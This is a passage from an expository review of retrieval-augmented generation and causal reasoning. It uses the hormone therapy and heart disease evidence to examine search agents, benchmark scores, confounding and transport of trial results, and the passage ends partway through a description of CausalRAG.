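If a search ranks the hormone trial fourth and the analysis by age fifth, the sum is 1/log₂5 + 1/log₂6, or about 0.82. The best possible order would give 1 + 1/log₂3, or about 1.63, so the score is 50. A model given only the top three results would receive neither passage. A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean that half the results are useful or that the system can answer half the questions.

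The first scores on BRIGHT, from 2024, were low. SFR-Embedding-Mistral led a general leaderboard for embedding models with a score of 59.0 but scored only 18.3 on BRIGHT. Scores on BRIGHT have since risen quickly.

| Date | System | BRIGHT score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Keyword search | 14.5 |
| July 2024 | Best embedding search with the original question | 22.5 |
| July 2024 | Keyword search using GPT-4's reasoning as the query | 27.0 |
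| June 2025 | Best system | 40.3 |
| August 2025 | Best system | about 46 |
| December 2025 | INF-X-Retriever | 63.4 |

The August figure is from *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025). *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) reports that INF-X-Retriever was still first on March 13, 2026.

Query rewriting produced much of the early progress. Using GPT-4's reasoning as the query almost doubled the score of keyword search and put it ahead of every embedding model that searched with the original question. Rerankers were less reliable. MiniLM, a small reranker, lowered the score from 14.5 to 8.3 when it reordered the top 100 keyword results, while GPT-4 raised it to 17.0 as a reranker. MiniLM probably moved up passages that looked relevant in the ordinary sense.

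Training retrievers on reasoning also helps. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) reports scores of 25.5 for RaDeR and 28.9 for DIVER, two retrievers trained this way, with the original questions. Zhao and colleagues list 33.8 for a third, BGE-Reasoner, and 23.7 for a general embedding model of about the same size.

INF-X-Retriever, developed by INF, is surprisingly simple. It uses a language model to extract what the user wants to know, then runs a single similarity search without a reranker. INF avoids searching with a draft answer because a draft is unnecessary if the model knows the answer and may mislead the search if it doesn't. A draft misled the search in the ehrlichiosis case in Kim and colleagues' study, although drafts helped on average in their tests.

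This approach may suit BRIGHT better than other tasks. In tests by Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, INF-X-Retriever scored 51.0 on ViDoRe v3, a benchmark of business documents. With a better embedding model for those documents it scored 62.3, still lower than the 64.4 that the embedding model scored alone. Some of BRIGHT's labels are also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues had experts recheck the StackExchange part and found that a considerable number of the passages labeled correct were only weakly related to their questions.

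### Letting the model search again

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, built an agent that could run any number of searches per question. The agent is a language model that gets the first results, writes new queries, and returns a ranked list of documents. With one search per question, their embedding model scored 38.3 on BRIGHT. The same embedding model scored 50.8 when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the queries, and 41.3 when gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote them.

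Part of the difference between the two language models may come from how often they searched. On ViDoRe v3, Opus 4.5 searched 9.2 times per question and gpt-oss-120b 2.4 times. The agent was also slow and expensive on this benchmark. It took an average of 107 seconds per question, compared with 0.67 seconds for a single search, and read about 764,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

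Other agents have produced similar results. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) reports BRIGHT scores of 53.4 for a new agent and 52.9 for NVIDIA's, this time using GPT-5.4-mini. In *AgenticRAG* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 could search for documents, look for text within them and open them. On a version of BRIGHT with whole web pages, its top result accounted for 49.6% of the correct pages on average, compared with 21.3% for a single search with OpenAI's embeddings and 11.4% for keyword search.

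Zhao and colleagues also tested how much the retriever matters once a model can search repeatedly. For 739 of the StackExchange questions, experts listed the points a good answer needs and collected evidence for each point. GPT-5-mini then answered 175 of these questions using different retrievers, and GPT-5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 against reference answers based on the experts' evidence.

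| Retriever | Score for a single search (0–100) | Answer quality after one round | After three rounds | When the model decided when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Reasoner-8B (reasoning-trained) | 68.0 | 3.95 | 4.31 | 4.43 |
| Qwen3-8B (general embeddings) | 49.5 | 3.74 | 4.10 | 4.49 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 40.3 | 3.67 | 4.12 | 4.42 |

The first column covers all 739 questions. Keyword search was far behind in a single search, but when the model could keep searching, it answered about as well with keyword search as with the best retriever. Zhao and colleagues explain that the model's follow-up queries use more concrete keywords, which are more likely to appear in the documents. GPT-5-mini may also have known many of the answers already, which would make all the retrievers look more alike.

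Searching again does not always help. In one case, the model searched 13 times for information about robot simulation software without finding either of the correct documents, then wrongly concluded that a plugin was out of date. Another search ran for 12 rounds, but its 60 results included only 28 different documents. In a third, all seven rounds covered only one half of a two-part question about climate records. The hormone search could fail in the same way if the model kept running new searches about cholesterol and never searched for heart attacks.

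Research agents can nevertheless be highly accurate. BrowseComp-Plus tests them on a fixed collection of web documents, some deliberately chosen as distractors, with 830 questions that are each meant to take a person more than two hours. LightOn, which makes the retriever Reason-ModernColBERT, reports that GPT-5 answered 87.6% of the questions correctly with it, compared with a previous best of 80.0%. The agent made about 13 searches per question, compared with a previous low of more than 21.

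These questions mostly ask for obscure facts, so they test persistence more than the ability to judge studies. Accurate answers can also be poorly sourced, and sourcing was still a problem in the 2026 test on Canadian case law.

### A register of open questions

Sometimes a model misses a passage that a search could have found because it never writes a query that would return it. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, call this search drift. One of their questions is who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. The publisher was Frederick Douglass. An ordinary search agent found a passage about William Cooper Nell, who had written for the paper, and used its remaining searches to look for Nell's wife.

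Their system, ExecutionRAG, adds a register of sub-questions to this agent:

1. It searches once with the original question, and the model uses the results to list what it needs to find out.
2. The agent searches for one open item at a time. The model marks an item as resolved when it thinks a passage has answered it, and the system records the passage.
3. Fixed rules stop open items from disappearing. The model can drop one only by giving a reason.
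4. The agent answers when nothing is open, or gives a partial answer when it runs out of searches.

The search tools, documents and language model (GPT-4o-mini) are the same with and without the register. So if the register leads the agent to a passage it had missed, the search tools could already have found it.

Wei and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 multi-step questions from MuSiQue. They assigned one cause to each wrong answer.

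| Cause of the wrong answer | Ordinary agent | With the register |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error, including answering too early | 52 | 138 |
| Gave up | 36 | 70 |
| Probable grading error | 81 | 91 |
| Total | 551 | 533 |

Wrong answers with missing evidence fell by 39%, but wrong answers overall fell by only 3%. Wei and colleagues conclude that once search improves, the main difficulty is checking whether the evidence is sufficient.

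However, the two columns classify errors differently. When the model marked an item in its register as resolved too early, Wei and colleagues counted a reasoning error, even if a passage was missing. The ordinary agent has no register, so they usually counted the same mistake as missing evidence. If all 138 reasoning errors were of this kind, the comparable count of missing evidence would be 372, barely better than 382. The true count is between 234 and 372.

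The evidence for the register is stronger on another dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 74.3% even though the agent read about the same amount of text. In the main test on MuSiQue, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 50.2%, but only from 42.3% to 42.8% with a different embedding model. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models may be better at deciding when they have enough evidence.

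The increase in abstentions is not necessarily bad. Abstaining counts as a failure on MuSiQue because every question has an answer, but it can be the best response to a causal question that nobody has studied properly. Ordinary RAG has no step for abstaining. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) reports that the top five search results lacked at least one needed passage for 39.5% of MuSiQue test questions, and that standard systems answer anyway.

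A register for the hormone question might include "find a randomized trial". The model could mark this item as resolved too early because the cholesterol passage comes from randomized trials. An item that named the outcome, such as "find a randomized trial that counted heart attacks", would make this mistake less likely, but the model would have to include the outcome when it wrote the item.

### Graphs built from the question

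Some RAG systems build a graph from the documents before anyone asks a question, usually by having a language model extract entities, such as people and places, and the links between them. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *You Don’t Need Pre-built Graphs for RAG*, argue that these graphs are expensive to build, need updating when the documents change, and may contain links that don't suit the question. They presented their alternative, LogicRAG, at the AI conference AAAI 2026.

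LogicRAG builds a graph from the question. A language model divides the question into sub-questions and draws an arrow from one to another if the second depends on the first one's answer. For the *North Star* question, the arrow would run from "Who published it?" to "Who married that person?" The system then searches for each sub-question after the ones it depends on. It combines sub-questions at the same stage into one search and keeps a running summary of what it has found. If a search doesn't return enough, the model can add more sub-questions.

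Chen and colleagues compared it with ordinary RAG and several systems that use pre-built graphs, all with GPT-4o-mini. HippoRAG2 was the strongest of the comparison systems overall. The table shows the share of answers that a language model judged correct.

| System | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, top three passages | 53.1% | 42.0% | 23.6% |
| HippoRAG2 | 61.9% | 47.1% | 32.6% |
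| LogicRAG | 62.6% | 62.5% | 37.5% |

LogicRAG's advantage on HotpotQA is small, and HippoRAG2 scored higher there, 56.7% to 54.8%, when the researchers checked only whether the answer contained the expected words. LogicRAG also took longer per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 9.8 seconds compared with 5.9, but it read less text and did not have to build a graph first, which often takes tens or hundreds of minutes.

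Wei and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. Their ordinary agent, which has search tools but no graph, answered 44.9% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 36.9% for the best system with a pre-built graph.

LogicRAG also sometimes answered too early. It used fewer rounds of search on four-step questions than on three-step ones, and Chen and colleagues found that the model sometimes became confident after finding only part of the evidence.

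These results give the better-search view encouraging but indirect support. LogicRAG's graph is not causal, because its arrows show the order in which to answer sub-questions. The pre-built graphs it beat were mostly general-purpose, and causal graphs could do better or worse.

### Where the causal judgment comes from

The model's search for randomized trials in the hormone example used the fact that women who choose to take hormones may differ from women who don't. The similarity formula doesn't contain that fact. One could object that using it is already a causal method, so finding the trial this way would not show that similarity is enough.

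The objection is right about similarity. On BRIGHT, help from GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 raised the scores while the documents and scoring formulas stayed the same. INF-X-Retriever, which runs a single similarity search, still needs a language model to work out what to search for. Much of the recent progress in search therefore comes from the models that write the queries.

But the objection supports the causal-structure view less than it might seem to. To ask for a trial, the model needs the general rule that random assignment makes groups comparable on average. The rule works even for a drug whose mechanism nobody understands, and a developer can put it in a prompt in one sentence. A graph that linked hormones to cholesterol and cholesterol to heart disease would not contain it. The rule does come from causal reasoning, since a graph with arrows from wealth to both hormone use and heart disease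 shows why the cohort study can mislead, but a system can follow the rule without drawing the graph for every question.

It is less clear whether models follow such a rule without prompting. BRIGHT, MuSiQue and BrowseComp-Plus don't grade whether a study can support a causal claim. If someone on StackExchange answered a question by linking to a confounded study, BRIGHT could count that study as a correct document. An agent could therefore get a high score without looking for a trial. A more direct test would use treatments for which cohort studies and trials disagree, and count how often agents looked for trials without being told to.

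Even an agent that always looked for trials would sometimes find none that fit the question. For a woman with symptoms during the menopause transition, the agent would have to decide how much the cohort study can establish and how far the results from older women apply to her.

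## What a passage can establish about causes, and for whom

On the testimony view, even a perfect search would leave errors from flawed studies or from applying a sound study to the wrong person. Hormone research is a good test of this view because a large trial contradicted years of cohort studies, and researchers have since explained much of the discrepancy.

### Why records alone do not settle what a treatment does

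Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, which limits what records alone can establish. A similar limit applies one level up Pearl's ladder, between interventions and counterfactuals. According to *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), a model of a higher level can answer lower-level questions, but a higher-level question cannot in general be reduced to a lower level.

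The invented example about wealth shows why. If the records don't include wealth, at least two explanations fit them perfectly.

| | If wealth explains the difference | If hormones explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Disease among women who take hormones | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Disease among women who don't | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Disease if every woman took hormones | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Disease if no woman took them | 4.0% | 5.2% |

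The first two rows are associations, and the last two are the results of interventions. A million more records of the same kind would make the first two rows more precise but wouldn't be evidence for one column over the other.

A randomized trial would distinguish these two explanations, but its results could still fit more than one account of what the hormones did to individual women. Suppose 4% of the women in each group develop heart disease. That would happen if the hormones affected nobody, but also if they caused the disease in 4% of women and prevented it in a different 4%. A woman who took hormones and became ill would have become ill anyway in the first case, but would have stayed well without them in the second.

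Cohort studies are still useful despite the theorem, because researchers often have good reasons for their assumptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also describes special cases in which experiments can settle counterfactuals, such as a system with no randomness. A retrieved passage that reports only an association can't answer a causal question without something more, which the search has to find or the model has to supply.

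### How text gets around the theorem

Zečević and colleagues call the causal statements in text a "loop hole" in the theorem and use a small model of chocolate and Nobel prizes to show how the loophole works.

In their model, half of all countries are wealthy. A wealthy country eats a lot of chocolate if a coin toss comes up heads, and wins many Nobel prizes if a second toss comes up heads. Other countries do neither. So 1/4 of all countries win many prizes. Among countries that eat a lot of chocolate, 1/2 do, because all of them are wealthy. Making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the overall share at 1/4, but someone who mistook the association for an effect would expect it to double.

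Suppose a document states that wealth influences both chocolate and prizes, and that chocolate has no effect on prizes. A reader who also knows the overall share can correctly answer 1/4 without running an experiment. Zečević and colleagues call this kind of source "meta", because people can answer causal questions about something else by observing it. A trial report in a RAG system's collection could likewise let a reader answer causal questions about hormones.

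*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) makes a stronger version of this reply. It argues that scientific writing is full of claims about interventions, such as what happens when someone holds one of several connected oscillators still, and that patterns in the text follow real causes because the writers understand those causes. This is reasonable for oscillators, which physicists understand well. It was less true of hormones, since many well-informed writers believed for years that hormones protected the heart. A hundred papers repeating that belief would add little evidence if they all relied on the same flawed comparisons.

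The limit applies to reading, not necessarily to language models. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that language models trained only to predict text could learn experimental strategies from a few examples with explanations. But using such a strategy requires the ability to intervene, which an AI agent with access to a laboratory would have and a system that only fetches passages would not.

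### What the hormone studies found

The Nurses' Health Study, a large American cohort, was one of the main sources of the belief that hormones protect the heart. *Postmenopausal estrogen therapy and cardiovascular disease* reported on 48,470 postmenopausal women in the study, followed for up to ten years. After adjustment for age and other risk factors, women taking estrogen had 44% less major coronary disease than women who had not taken it (relative risk 0.56). In *Postmenopausal estrogen and progestin use and the risk of cardiovascular disease*, Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues extended the study to 59,337 women and up to 16 years, and also examined estrogen combined with progestin, a synthetic form of progesterone. Their 1997 summary, *Hormone replacement therapy & cardiovascular disease*, gives a relative risk of 0.39 for the combination.

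The Women's Health Initiative then tested the combination in a randomized trial. Its report, *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002), covers 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, of whom 8,506 received the hormones and 8,102 a placebo. The table compares the trial with the cohort results, including averages from a 1998 review cited in Suissa's *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (2012). The trial result is a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly new cases occur in two groups and can be read here much like a relative risk. The last column gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

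| Source of the result | Treatment | Relative risk of coronary heart disease | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' Health Study, up to 10 years | Estrogen | 0.56 | 0.40–0.80 |
| Nurses' Health Study, up to 16 years | Estrogen and progestin | 0.39 | 0.19–0.78 |
| Observational studies combined, 1998 | Estrogen | 0.70 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Observational studies combined, 1998 | Estrogen and progestin | 0.66 | 0.53–0.84 |
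| Women's Health Initiative trial, 2002 | Estrogen and progestin | 1.29 | 1.02–1.63 |

The 29% increase in the trial meant 7 more cases of coronary heart disease for every 10,000 women treated for a year. There were also 8 more strokes and 8 more invasive breast cancers, but 5 fewer hip fractures, and no clear difference in deaths. The trial's safety board recommended stopping it after an average of 5.2 years because of the breast cancers and because the overall risks seemed to exceed the benefits. In a separate trial of estrogen alone, among women who had had a hysterectomy, strokes increased but coronary heart disease did not.

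A RAG system searching the medical literature in 2001 for whether hormones prevent heart disease in healthy women would have found many cohort studies but no large completed trial. Better search could not have corrected its answer, because the trial report that would have done so did not yet exist. This case is the clearest support for the testimony view. The system could still have given a good answer by stating that the evidence was observational, but many experts would have considered this too cautious. According to *Getting It Right*, some critics objected that the trial was unethical because half the women would miss the "known benefits" of hormones.

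### Why the cohort studies and the trial disagreed

Confounding is the usual explanation. According to *Getting It Right*, women who took hormones in the cohort studies were generally leaner, better educated and less likely to smoke than those who did not, and they were more likely to exercise and seek medical care. Any of these differences could make hormones look protective. But later analyses suggest that confounding was only part of the problem.

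Another part of the explanation was when researchers started counting. In the trials, combined therapy raised the risk of heart attacks in the first years of use, and the risk then fell. Cohort studies often compared non-users with women who were already taking hormones. *Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains that by the time the studies began, most of these users had already passed the risky early period. A study that enrolled only women without heart disease would exclude users who had already had a heart attack soon after starting hormones. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* calls this prevalent user bias and recommends counting only women who are just starting treatment.

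Prentice, Langer and colleagues (2005), in *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, tested these explanations by comparing the Women's Health Initiative trial with 53,054 women from the cohort study run alongside it. A third of these women were taking the combination when they joined. When the researchers adjusted only for age, the hazard ratios for heart disease, stroke and blood clots were 39–48% lower in the cohort than in the trial. After they also adjusted for confounders and for how long each woman had been taking hormones, the two studies gave fairly similar results, although some difference remained for stroke.

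*Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments* (Hernán, Alonso and colleagues, 2008) reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study as a series of trials. Each trial compared eligible women who started combined hormone therapy with eligible women who did not. The analysis kept each woman in her original group even if she later stopped or started hormones, as a standard trial analysis would.

The hazard ratio for coronary heart disease was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 for the whole period, which suggests possible early harm and no clear overall effect. The same cohort had earlier produced a relative risk of 0.39. The new estimates are uncertain, and the confidence interval for the first two years runs from 0.92 to 2.20. Hernán and colleagues conclude that the disagreement with the trial could largely come from differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up.

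Suissa puts more emphasis on immortal time bias, in which a study wrongly counts time before treatment as time on treatment. His worked example is about inhaled steroids for lung disease. Suppose researchers follow 12,000 users and 12,000 non-users after they leave hospital, for 9,000 person-years in each group. (One person-year is one person followed for one year.) 1,000 users and 1,400 non-users die, so users seem to die at 0.71 times the rate of non-users.

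But the study classifies anyone who fills a prescription within 90 days as a user from the first day. If users wait 45 days on average, 1,500 of their person-years come before they have taken the drug. They could not have died in that time, because anyone who did would never have become a user. Moving these years to the non-users leaves users with 1,000 deaths in 7,500 person-years and non-users with 1,400 in 10,500. Both rates are 13.3 per 100 person-years, so the apparent benefit disappears. Suissa argues that some hormone studies made the same kind of mistake.

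This history complicates the rule that systems should prefer trials to cohort studies. Hernán and colleagues got results close to the trial's from cohort data because, as in the trial, they examined what happens to women who start hormones. Comparing women who have taken hormones for years with other women answers a different question, and the word "users" in a passage could refer to either group. A system that labels each study only as a trial or a cohort would miss this difference.

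It also shows a limit on what a model can do with a passage, however well it reasons. Nobody could have calculated the 1.42 from the published 0.39, because that required records of when each woman started hormones and when she became ill, which Hernán and colleagues used. A published abstract normally gives the comparisons the researchers chose to make, and a reader who spots a flaw in them can trust them less but usually can't work out the right answer.

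### How the answer changes with age

The trial's average also hides differences between women. *Cardiovascular Risk Associated with Menopause and Menopause Hormone Therapy* notes that the women in the two trials were 63 on average, had mostly reached menopause more than ten years earlier, and did not have hot flashes. Doctors mainly prescribe hormones to younger women with hot flashes.

*Advances in hormone replacement therapy* gives the trials' relative risks of coronary heart disease for different groups.

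| Estrogen and progestin, by years since menopause | Relative risk | Estrogen alone, by age | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 | 0.89 | 50–59 | 0.63 |
| 10–19 | 1.22 | 60–69 | 0.94 |
| 20 or more | 1.71 | 70–79 | 1.11 |

These figures are much less certain than the overall result because each group contains far fewer cases than the whole trial. *Postmenopausal hormone therapy and risk of cardiovascular disease by age* (2007) combined both trials. Women within ten years of menopause had 6 fewer cases of coronary heart disease per 10,000 person-years with hormones than with a placebo, while women 20 or more years past it had 17 more. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the trend was not statistically significant and came mainly from the trial of estrogen alone. Stroke risk increased by about 9 cases per 10,000 person-years, regardless of age.

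Another trial, ELITE, tested whether timing matters. According to *Coronary Artery Disease in Women*, estrogen slowed the early, symptomless stages of artery disease in women who started it within six years of menopause but not in women who started more than ten years after. This is good randomized evidence, but like the cholesterol passage, it doesn't measure heart attacks.

According to The Medical Letter's *Label Changes for Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products* (2026), the 2025 analysis found that hormones did not increase heart and artery disease among women in their fifties with moderate to severe hot flashes or similar symptoms, but significantly increased it among women aged 70 or over. Among women in their sixties, estrogen alone was associated with an increase that could have been due to chance.

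A careful answer to the running question would therefore be that hormone therapy has not been shown to prevent heart disease, and that it seems not to increase the risk for most women who start it in their fifties but does increase it for women in their seventies. It should add that the risk of stroke is a separate question.

### An official sentence with no study behind it

American drug regulators have since changed their position, so a search can now find new documents. In November 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services announced the removal of several warnings from the labels of hormone products. The Food and Drug Administration approved new labels for six products in February 2026. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) reports that three more followed on October 30, bringing the total to nine.

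The new labels no longer mention cardiovascular disease, breast cancer or probable dementia in the boxed warning, the most prominent part of the label. Warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere in the prescribing information. The FDA recommends starting hormones before age 60 or within ten years of menopause. The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin for doctors, still advises against using hormones solely to prevent heart disease.

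However, the HHS announcement from November states that women "may also reduce their risk of cardiovascular diseases by as much as 50%" and cites no study for it. The preceding sentence, about deaths and fractures, begins with "Randomized studies show", so a reader could easily assume the 50% also comes from randomized trials. The figure looks more like the 40–50% reduction that Prentice and colleagues attribute to observational research. The FDA's announcement in February repeats the sentence about deaths and fractures but leaves out the 50%.

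A RAG system would be likely to select this passage because it is recent, comes from a government department, and directly addresses the question. An answer that cited it would pass the "According to P, s" test. A filter that favored official sources would probably rank it above The Medical Letter's account of the trials, even though that account gives a better answer.

Official and expert sources can also disagree about simpler facts. The Medical Letter attributes the label changes to an analysis by an FDA advisory committee. EconoTimes, citing The Guardian, reports that the FDA did not convene such a committee, while HHS refers to an "expert panel". The Medical Letter may have meant this panel, but a system that retrieved only its account would have no evidence that the sources conflict.

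### Carrying a result over to other people

Even a perfect trial gives results for the people who took part. Applying these results to others is called transport, and Pearl and Bareinboim worked out when the data justify it. Let P describe the people in the trial and P* the people the question is about. Let z be a characteristic, such as age group, that differs between the two populations and affects the result. If certain conditions hold, then

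P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here x is the treatment and y is the outcome. The formula multiplies the trial's result for each group z by that group's share of the new population, then adds up the products. The effect of the hormones is the total with hormones as x minus the total with a placebo as x.

Suppose that hormones prevent 1 case of heart disease per 1,000 younger women and cause 3 cases per 1,000 older women. These numbers are invented. In a trial, 30% of participants are younger and 70% are older. In the population a doctor wants to treat, 90% are younger and 10% are older.

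| | Younger women | Older women | Average effect per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 30% × −1 = −0.3 | 70% × 3 = +2.1 | +1.8 |
| Doctor's patients | 90% × −1 = −0.9 | 10% × 3 = +0.3 | −0.6 |

The same treatment causes harm on average in the trial and prevents disease on average among the doctor's patients, and both results are correct. With these numbers, the average effect would be zero in a population where 75% of the women were younger.

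A passage that reports only "+1.8 per 1,000" would be accurate, causal and on topic, but it would still mislead the doctor. The −0.6 would mislead an older patient, because for one person the formula puts all the weight on her own group, where the estimate is +3.

The formula follows from splitting the new population into groups:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

This is always true, but it contains quantities that nobody has measured in the new population. To get from here to the usable version, one has to replace P*(y | do(x), z) with the trial's P(y | do(x), z), and P*(z | do(x)) with P*(z). Each replacement needs a justification, and using the result also requires the right data:

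- **The groups respond alike.** Within each group, the treatment would lead to the same risk in both populations. This fails if the populations also differ in something else that matters, such as smoking, and z doesn't include it.
- **The treatment doesn't change z.** Age qualifies. Cholesterol after a year on hormones does not, because the hormones may have changed it.
- **The trial covers every group.** A trial of women aged 50 to 79 has no results for a woman of 45.
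- **The treatment and outcome are the same.** Results for a tablet may not hold for a patch, and results for heart attacks may not hold for strokes.
- **The data are available.** Someone has to know the trial's results for each group and how common each group is in the new population.

Hormone therapy makes several of these hard to satisfy. The Medical Letter notes that doctors now rarely prescribe the tablets used in the Women's Health Initiative trials. Common products contain estrogen identical to the body's own, and doctors often prescribe them as patches to lower the risk of blood clots. Patches may also be safer for the heart, but the formula can't show this because the trials did not test them.

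To apply the formula, a search would need to find both the results by age and the ages of the doctor's patients. The results would be in a trial report, but the patients' ages would be in a clinic's records or in prescription statistics. Those records and statistics may not mention heart disease, so a similarity search for the original question would be unlikely to return them. For a single patient, the missing information is usually something only she or her doctor can provide, so the most useful next step might be to ask her age instead of running another search.

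### Older tests of whether models tell the difference

A model could avoid many of these mistakes by identifying what kind of evidence it has and whom that evidence is about. Early tests were discouraging, though they used models that are now several generations old.

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Jin and colleagues introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 problems. Each problem lists which variables are correlated, and the model must decide whether a causal conclusion follows. The 17 models they tested did little better than chance. Training on similar problems helped, but the trained models failed again when the researchers changed the variables' names or the wording. Corr2Cause tests formal reasoning, so it doesn't show how a model would read a medical study.

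Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, distinguished between recalling familiar causal relationships and working out new ones. They wrote causal questions based on news too recent to be in the models' training data. On the harder version, Claude 3 Opus, a leading model of 2024, got fewer than 70% right, and the much smaller Llama 2 7B got about 50%. Both had done better on older tests, whose questions may have been in their training data. This supports the idea that the models relied on memory, but questions about recent news can also be hard because a model lacks the background facts. Chi and colleagues' remedy partly assumes that such facts are missing, since it retrieves general knowledge for the model to use.

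Wan, Wallace and Klein came closest to testing retrieval in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024). They gave models real web pages that took opposite sides on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. A page's relevance to the question influenced the models most. Features that people tend to value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect. References and tone are poor substitutes for study design, since the HHS announcement could score well on tone. But a model that favors relevance above all would repeat the similarity search's mistake.

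### Losing track of whom a study was about

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) checked whether 4,900 summaries from ten models had broader conclusions than the original texts. One common change was from the past tense to the present, which can turn a finding about particular people ("the treatment was effective in these patients") into a claim that seems to apply to everyone ("the treatment is effective").

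In a direct comparison, the models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain such broad conclusions. Even when asked for accuracy, several leading models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralized in 26–73% of their summaries, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. These results may not hold for models released since the study.

Such a summary deletes z from the transport formula. This matters especially for systems that search in several steps and keep only a running summary. If the first summary reduces the trial's age-specific results to "hormones increase heart disease", the model can't recover the difference between women in their fifties and women in their seventies unless it goes back to the original passage.

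Splitting a document into passages can also delete z. The abstract of the 2002 trial report gives the women's ages near the beginning and the hazard ratio in the middle, so a passage with the hazard ratio might not include their ages.

### Newer tests of how models weigh evidence

Two papers from 2026 look more directly at the strength of evidence. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* tested 22 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on claims from clinical medicine. Each claim had a grade for how well evidence supports it, on a four-level scale from high to very low. The researchers tried to predict the grade from the numbers inside each model as it processed the claim, and separately asked the model to state the grade.

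The strength of the evidence could be recovered from the models' internal numbers but not from the grades the models stated. A developer who adds a step asking the model how strong the evidence is may therefore get an unreliable answer, even when the model holds useful information. A separate program that reads the internal numbers might do better, but only for models whose internals are accessible. The test also used claims without the studies behind them, so it doesn't show whether a model can judge the strength of a study it is reading for the first time.

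*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests how models weigh actual results. In each test, the model reads a hypothesis, such as that a drug makes a gene less active in one type of cancer cell. It then sees up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers know the answer from an experiment that the model doesn't see. The tests cover drug experiments, experiments that switch off genes, and observational studies linking genes to human traits.

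They scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the truth, which is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the hypothesis is true and 0.64 if it is false. Half of the hypotheses were true, and a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.25.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better than 0.25. Given one true and one false hypothesis, they would rate the true one higher about three-quarters of the time, but their probabilities were generally too low. This may partly be because the researchers balanced the data, since true hypotheses are probably less common in ordinary experiments. Telling the models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but made them worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

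Igoe and colleagues also measured how much each new result changed a model's mind. They used the weight of evidence,

w = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

where the odds are p / (1 − p). A model that moves from 50% to 80% has moved from odds of 1 to odds of 4, so w is 10 × log₁₀ 4, or about 6. Comparing these weights with the true answers shows whether the model changes its mind by the right amount. The models tended to overreact, with larger changes than the results justified.

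The models also misjudged which results were relevant. In the drug experiments, experts had ranked the evidence by how closely it related to the hypothesis. All the models gave too little weight to results for other drugs that work the same way, and the leading models gave too much weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects across all genes. This is a problem of applicability, since the model has to judge whether a result for one drug holds for another. A similar mistake with hormones would be to rely on an overall average when a result for a closely related treatment or group of women was available.

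Training an open model, Qwen3-30B, to give accurate probabilities helped considerably, and its best version reached a Brier score of 0.177. When one of the three fields was left out of training, the model still gave probabilities on about the right scale in that field, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Judging evidence well seems to depend partly on knowing the subject, so a model trained in some fields may not judge evidence as well in others.

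The order of the results also affected the models' conclusions. In a RAG system, the search usually sets the order, so two systems could retrieve identical passages and reach different answers because one ranked a cohort study above a trial. Igoe and colleagues did not test how models choose between a trial and a cohort study that disagree, because they kept experiments and observational studies in separate sets.

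## Retrieval guided by causal graphs

Supporters of the causal-structure view propose extracting causal links from documents and searching along them. A causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, could lead a search from the fall in the pound back to Brexit even if the two articles shared few words. Since 2025, several research groups have built RAG systems around such graphs.

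Most of these systems beat ordinary RAG in their developers' tests, but the reason is often unclear. They usually give the model more text and call it more often, as do systems whose graphs aren't causal.

### How CausalRAG follows a path

Wang and colleagues designed CausalRAG to work in five steps:

1. Before any question arrives, a language model reads the documents and extracts a graph. The nodes are entities or concepts, and the links are relationships between them.
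2. When a question arrives, the system finds the k nodes whose embeddings are closest to the question's.
3. It follows the links outward from those nodes for s steps and collects what it reaches.
4. A language model picks out the causal paths in this material and writes a summary of them.
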